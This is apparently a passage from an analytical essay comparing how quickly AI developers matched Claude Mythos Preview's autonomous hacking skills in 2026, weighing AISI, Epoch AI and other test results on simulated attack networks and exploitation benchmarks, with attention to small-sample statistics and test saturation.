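Writing style is weaker evidence. Some researchers compare which words and phrases different models overuse, then use the results to draw a kind of family tree. One comparison seems to show that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this comparison, and he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

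The new restrictions may eventually provide a better test. If rivals fall further behind after leaders close a route for copying, copying was probably important to them. If the lag stays the same, they either have the know-how or have found another source of answers. Models from late 2026 can't settle this, because their developers could have used answers they collected in the summer.

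## Claude Mythos in 2026: one developer's breakthrough or a general trend

Rivals had little chance to copy Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Over the following months, government testers measured Mythos and its rivals on the same tests, which allowed observers to check that estimate.

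### The first model to finish the network

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, tests whether a model can complete a 32-step attack by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos also solved 73% of separate expert-level tasks, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. It did not finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site.

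Being the first to finish makes the improvement look bigger than it was. Suppose a model completes each step 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt. It would finish all 32 steps in about 3% of attempts, so in ten attempts it would most likely never finish. A model that completes each step 96% of the time would finish in about 27% of attempts. The real steps vary in difficulty, but small gains per step have a similar effect, to some extent, in any long test. The average number of steps completed, which rose from 16 to 22, is therefore a fairer measure of progress than the number of complete runs, which rose from zero to three.

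The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in April. He pointed out that scores on Cybench, an older hacking test, had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and he thought Mythos mostly continued that progress. Mowshowitz replied in *Claude Mythos #3* that the jump in underlying ability was still unexpectedly large. He added that crossing a threshold can matter in practice even when progress towards it is smooth, since a model that can finish an attack is more dangerous than one that nearly can.

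### OpenAI's match after 23 days

On 30 April AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and AISI tested it within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement. That is too short for a new training run, so OpenAI must have done nearly all the work before Anthropic published anything about Mythos. Sam Altman was already describing "similar results to Anthropic" from one of OpenAI's models by 9 April, when Wiblin (2026) recorded *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary of Anthropic's documents.

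GPT-5.5 is also about as clear a case of reproduction as outsiders are likely to see. OpenAI could hardly have trained it on Mythos's answers, because so few organisations had access and there was so little time. OpenAI may have picked up rumours or hired people who knew something, but it still had to build the model. Anyone who inferred from Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI didn't know how to reach this level was already wrong that day.

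The 23 days do not measure how far apart the companies were. Wiblin recounts an incident from "a few months ago", when Anthropic was testing an early version of Mythos. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it.

### Why ten attempts can't rank two models

Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, which is almost no evidence that Mythos is better. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, they would get different numbers of successes in about four out of five such comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for Mythos and about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5. AISI would have had to run each model nearly 300 times to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence.

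The average number of steps completed uses more of the information in each attempt, because a run that stalls at step 25 counts for more than one that stalls at step 5. Both models averaged about 22 steps.

The 2.8-point difference on the expert tasks can't be used to rank them either, because it falls within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. Mythos's score had also dropped from 73% in AISI's first report to 68.6% in the later comparison, a bigger change than the gap between the two models. On the evidence available in April, GPT-5.5 and the version of Mythos that AISI had tested were too close to rank.

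### The stronger version of Mythos

The version of Mythos Preview tested made a difference. On 13 May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

| AISI test | Mythos, first version tested | Mythos, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
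| The Last Ones, complete runs | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower, complete runs | None | 3 of 10 | None |

The dates in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggest that Mythos had not improved since April. Some people concluded that it had, including Shah (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it "appears to have gained new capabilities". Epoch AI identifies AISI's newer checkpoint with the version that Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April, which was much stronger than an early internal checkpoint. If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5.5 had matched a model that Anthropic had already surpassed by the day of its announcement.

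The new counts suggest that Mythos was ahead but don't establish it. If the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes between them, there would be a more than one-in-three chance of a split at least as uneven as six to three. The Cooling Tower result also favors Mythos, but it rests on only three successes. Tests that AISI hadn't designed provided better evidence that Mythos was ahead.

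### Seven months ahead of the trend

In June, Epoch AI used its cybersecurity index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, to compare the models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. It estimated that the stronger version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

Mythos had in April roughly the score that the trend would have reached in November, and GPT-5.5 had the score for July. At the usual pace, the field would have needed about four months to get from GPT-5.5's score to Mythos's. That lead is real but much smaller than the upper end of Anthropic's forecast. The two intervals overlap and are wide enough that the lead could easily be two months or eight.

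Both models were above the trend, and a breakthrough known only to Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI also jumped ahead in the same month. On one reading of the index, about three of the seven months came from something the two companies had in common, such as larger models or better training on code, and the other four came from something particular to Anthropic. AISI found the same pattern with a different measure. In February it had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin.

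The shared jump did not extend to every large, well-funded developer. Meta released Muse Spark in the same month as GPT-5.5, and it scored 0% on the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on that test, according to figures that Epoch AI collected from the companies' own reports.

The index also depends on which tests it includes. Much of Mythos's improvement came from four tests: ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both new; AISI's simulated networks; and a test Anthropic built itself. A developer may do better on its own test because it used that test to guide its work, so an index without Anthropic's test would be a useful check.

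### When the tests are too easy

The older tests could not have shown the gap. Wiblin reported in April that Mythos had saturated all the existing tests of hacking skill, scoring close to 100%. AISI had the same problem with the six longest of its separate tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

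A small difference between high scores can hide a large difference in ability. Suppose one model scores 95% on an easy test and another scores 98%. Their odds of solving a task are 19 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the better model's odds are about 2.6 times as high. If that ratio also holds on a harder test where the weaker model scores 33%, the better model will score 56%, a gap of 23 points rather than three.

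Flawed questions make saturation harder to spot, because the highest possible score may be well below 100%. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether a model can turn each of 898 real software vulnerabilities into the most serious kind of attack. ExploitGym estimates that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of them, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Someone unaware of this ceiling might think a model scoring 60% still had much room to improve.

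Limits on computation have a similar effect. In AISI's first test, models kept getting further through The Last Ones as they processed more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. A score therefore depends on the token budget as well as the model, and a ranking at one budget may not hold at ten times that budget. AISI says recent models benefit more than older ones from a higher limit, so a low limit makes the newest models look closer to their predecessors than they are.

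### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Much of the disagreement about Mythos came from treating finding software flaws and exploiting them as one skill. Exploiting a flaw means producing something that uses it to make the software do what its makers didn't intend. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender who finds a flaw can repair it without exploiting it.

Mythos's lead was clearest in exploitation. Wiblin cites Anthropic's figures for Firefox, in which Claude Opus 4.6 turned a flaw it had identified into a serious exploit 1% of the time, and Mythos 72%. Epoch AI, whose index consists mostly of exploitation tests, concluded that Mythos was much better at exploitation than GPT-5.5.

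The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but so could a sudden increase in spending, because companies that spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them with any reasonably good model. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and OpenAI had started a similar programme.

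The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. This weakens the claim that only Mythos could have found them, but it doesn't show that a small model would have made the same discoveries, because recognising a flaw someone has already found may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

A better test came from curl, widely used software for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly checked the code with several AI tools before Mythos arrived, so any new flaw would be one those tools had missed. Mythos found one flaw of low severity and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems to a more advanced degree than the earlier tools. One heavily checked program can't settle the question, because there may have been very little left to find. But if Mythos had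 been as far ahead at finding flaws as it was at exploiting them, it would probably have found more in curl.

Epoch AI judges that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and telling which flaws were serious. Its skill at exploiting flaws probably helps with both, since exploiting a suspected flaw proves that it is real.

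This also explains how careful people reached opposite conclusions. Based on AISI's tests, Schneier (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the two models were comparable. This is still plausible for finding flaws, but AISI published the stronger version's results the same day, which made the claim out of date for hacking in general.

### Where the lead came from

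Anthropic has said a little about how it made the advance. Its *System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, says the gains the company can identify are "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It gave outside reviewers more detail but would not publish it, and it concedes that this is the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly".

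This statement comes from a section about general ability, and hacking was only one of the things that had improved. Wiblin explains that Anthropic was trying to find out whether AI had begun to speed up the company's research, and Anthropic's answer was that people had made the advance. People have read it as an admission that Anthropic has a secret method, which would support the view that rivals lacked know-how, but it doesn't rule out that researchers at other companies had made a similar advance.

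Part of the jump may have been Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. The writer Ramez Naam tried to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale. His figures put Anthropic's earlier models well below OpenAI's in general ability and Mythos slightly above them. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the analysis meant much. If Naam is roughly right, the advance was large for Anthropic, but outsiders could learn little from it about what OpenAI lacked.

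A second explanation is that Mythos is larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Mowshowitz argues that it fits the earlier trend, given its extra size and the time that had passed. Based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, Greenblatt speculated that training took around 10^27 FLOP, which would be roughly in line with the long-run growth of the largest training runs. New chips may have made a run of that size affordable, but Anthropic doesn't mention chips or compute in its statement, so that part is conjecture.

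Size and human research are compatible explanations. Mowshowitz himself writes that Anthropic "figured out how to usefully train a Mythos-size model", which would be its researchers' achievement. In that case, a rival would have needed both the compute and the knowledge of how to use it.

The results of Anthropic's smaller models suggest that size is part of the explanation. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on Anthropic's earlier trend in general ability and scored 48.6% on AISI's expert tasks, 20 points below Mythos. Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% on Irregular's test, a little over half of Mythos Preview's score. If Anthropic had found a method that worked equally well at every size, these models would probably have benefited more. They may have been too far along in training to use it, though this is less plausible for Opus 4.8, which came later.

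The third explanation is that Mythos was just the next routine pretraining run. The forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* uses the phrase "a new big base model" to explain why Mythos remembers facts better and makes fewer things up. It does not attribute the hacking skills to pretraining, and it also quotes Anthropic's statement about human research. A new base model probably contributed, but the run was hardly routine if it lifted Anthropic so far above its own trend.

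| Explanation | What it predicts for rivals | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A method only Anthropic knew | No rival gets close until the method leaks or someone rediscovers it | OpenAI was close within weeks |
| A larger model, with the skill to train it | The richest rivals match it soon and poorer ones later | OpenAI was close within weeks, Meta wasn't, and Moonshot took about half a year |
| A routine pretraining run | Every developer gets the same skills from its next large run | Meta's next model scored 0% on Irregular's test |

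The explanation that best fits these results is a larger model and the skill to train it, though three rivals are too few to rule out many other explanations. Meta's result is hard to explain by money alone, because Meta could afford a large run. But it was still rebuilding its methods after Llama 4, and it may not have made Muse Spark as large as Mythos.

The hacking skills probably needed no special effort. According to Wiblin, Anthropic had mostly been making its models smarter and better at programming, and the hacking skills were a by-product. AISI gave the same explanation for both Mythos and GPT-5.5 in April. This helps explain why two companies reached a new level of hacking skill at about the same time. Both had been working for years on programming, which brings in much of their revenue, and neither needed to know that the other was about to do the same.

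### How open-weight models caught up

The developers of open-weight models started further behind. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills, but AISI found that it only matched closed models from before the April jump.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. The score comes from ExploitBench, which measures how far models get in exploiting 41 real flaws in a browser component. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%. AISI carried out the study with CAISI, its American counterpart, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives results for The Last Ones. Here they are beside AISI's earlier ones:

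| Model | Released or announced | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 |
| Most capable US models at the time of the July study | | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was more than 11 steps behind the leading models of July but only five behind the first version of Mythos that AISI had tested, so more than half of the gap was progress the leaders had made since April. Kimi K3 was slightly better than the best model of February, which puts it about five months behind, an ordinary lag for an open-weight model. It also finished the network in one of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before April.

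One proposed reason for the gap was that Moonshot had trained its model on Claude's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* pointed out that Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so those answers would contain few examples of it. The explanation is reasonable, but it would lead us to expect the weakness to persist, which it didn't.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results behind AISI's December finding that it was level with Claude Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview:

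| AISI's new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small corporate network | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version of the same network | Finished once | Came close |
| Hardest network | Not finished | Not finished |

The first row happens to have the same scores as AISI's April comparison of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it can't be used to rank the two models either. It does support the weaker claim that they are in the same range. Unlike in the April comparison, the tests here were hard enough that neither model scored near the top.

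Moonshot reached this level without another pretraining run, by giving the base model it already had more post-training. In July it had mostly lacked the compute and practice tasks for post-training, and the engineering to use them. An observer who concluded from Kimi K3's July score that Moonshot needed a bigger base model, or a breakthrough like Anthropic's, would have been wrong. The base model was already very large, at roughly three trillion parameters, so the result is compatible with the idea that size matters.

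It is less clear how much of this work was aimed at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. If so, either the removal had little effect or the model would otherwise have done even better than Mythos 5. Either would fit the view that hacking skills come largely from general skill at programming and long tasks. Moonshot might also have overstated what it removed, and outsiders can't check its training data.

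An open-weight developer released a model in the range of Mythos about six and a half months after Anthropic's April announcement. If Anthropic was right about GLM-5.3, Z.ai released one sooner. Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos did not prevent either release, though they may have delayed both.

The closed models had moved ahead again by then. Martin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken through AISI's hardest network, where Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had failed. This means that Moonshot had matched the frontier of June, and that AISI could say in December that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held. The result doesn't put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, because Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

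### Which early verdicts held up

By December, the tests had settled several of the claims that people made in the first months.

| Verdict | When | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate, reported by Axios: 6 to 18 months until another company releases similar skills | April | Far too long for OpenAI if "similar" means the first version tested; about right for Moonshot |
| Wiblin: Mythos is far ahead of schedule, and Anthropic is probably not alone | April | Both parts held up |
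| Mowshowitz: months for OpenAI, one to two years for open-weight models | April | Too slow for open-weight models; for OpenAI it depends on the version of Mythos |
| The Decoder: GPT-5.5 matches Mythos | April | True of the first version tested, but not of the one Anthropic's partners were using |
| Schneier: GPT-5.5 is as good at finding flaws | May | Still plausible, but it doesn't extend to exploiting them |
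| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 is significantly below the frontier | July | True, but Moonshot's next model was in the range of Mythos three months later |

The sceptics who dismissed Mythos as hype were the most mistaken. They were right that finding flaws was not new and that AISI's first comparison showed no clear lead over GPT-5.5. But the harder tests published since then showed a large advance in exploitation by both Mythos and OpenAI's model.

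Those who saw proof that Anthropic had left its rivals behind were little more accurate. Their best evidence was that no other model had finished The Last Ones, but by late July UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had, as well as Kimi K3. The two best of the four finished it in 6 and 7 of ten attempts, about as often as the version of Mythos that had seemed out of reach in May.
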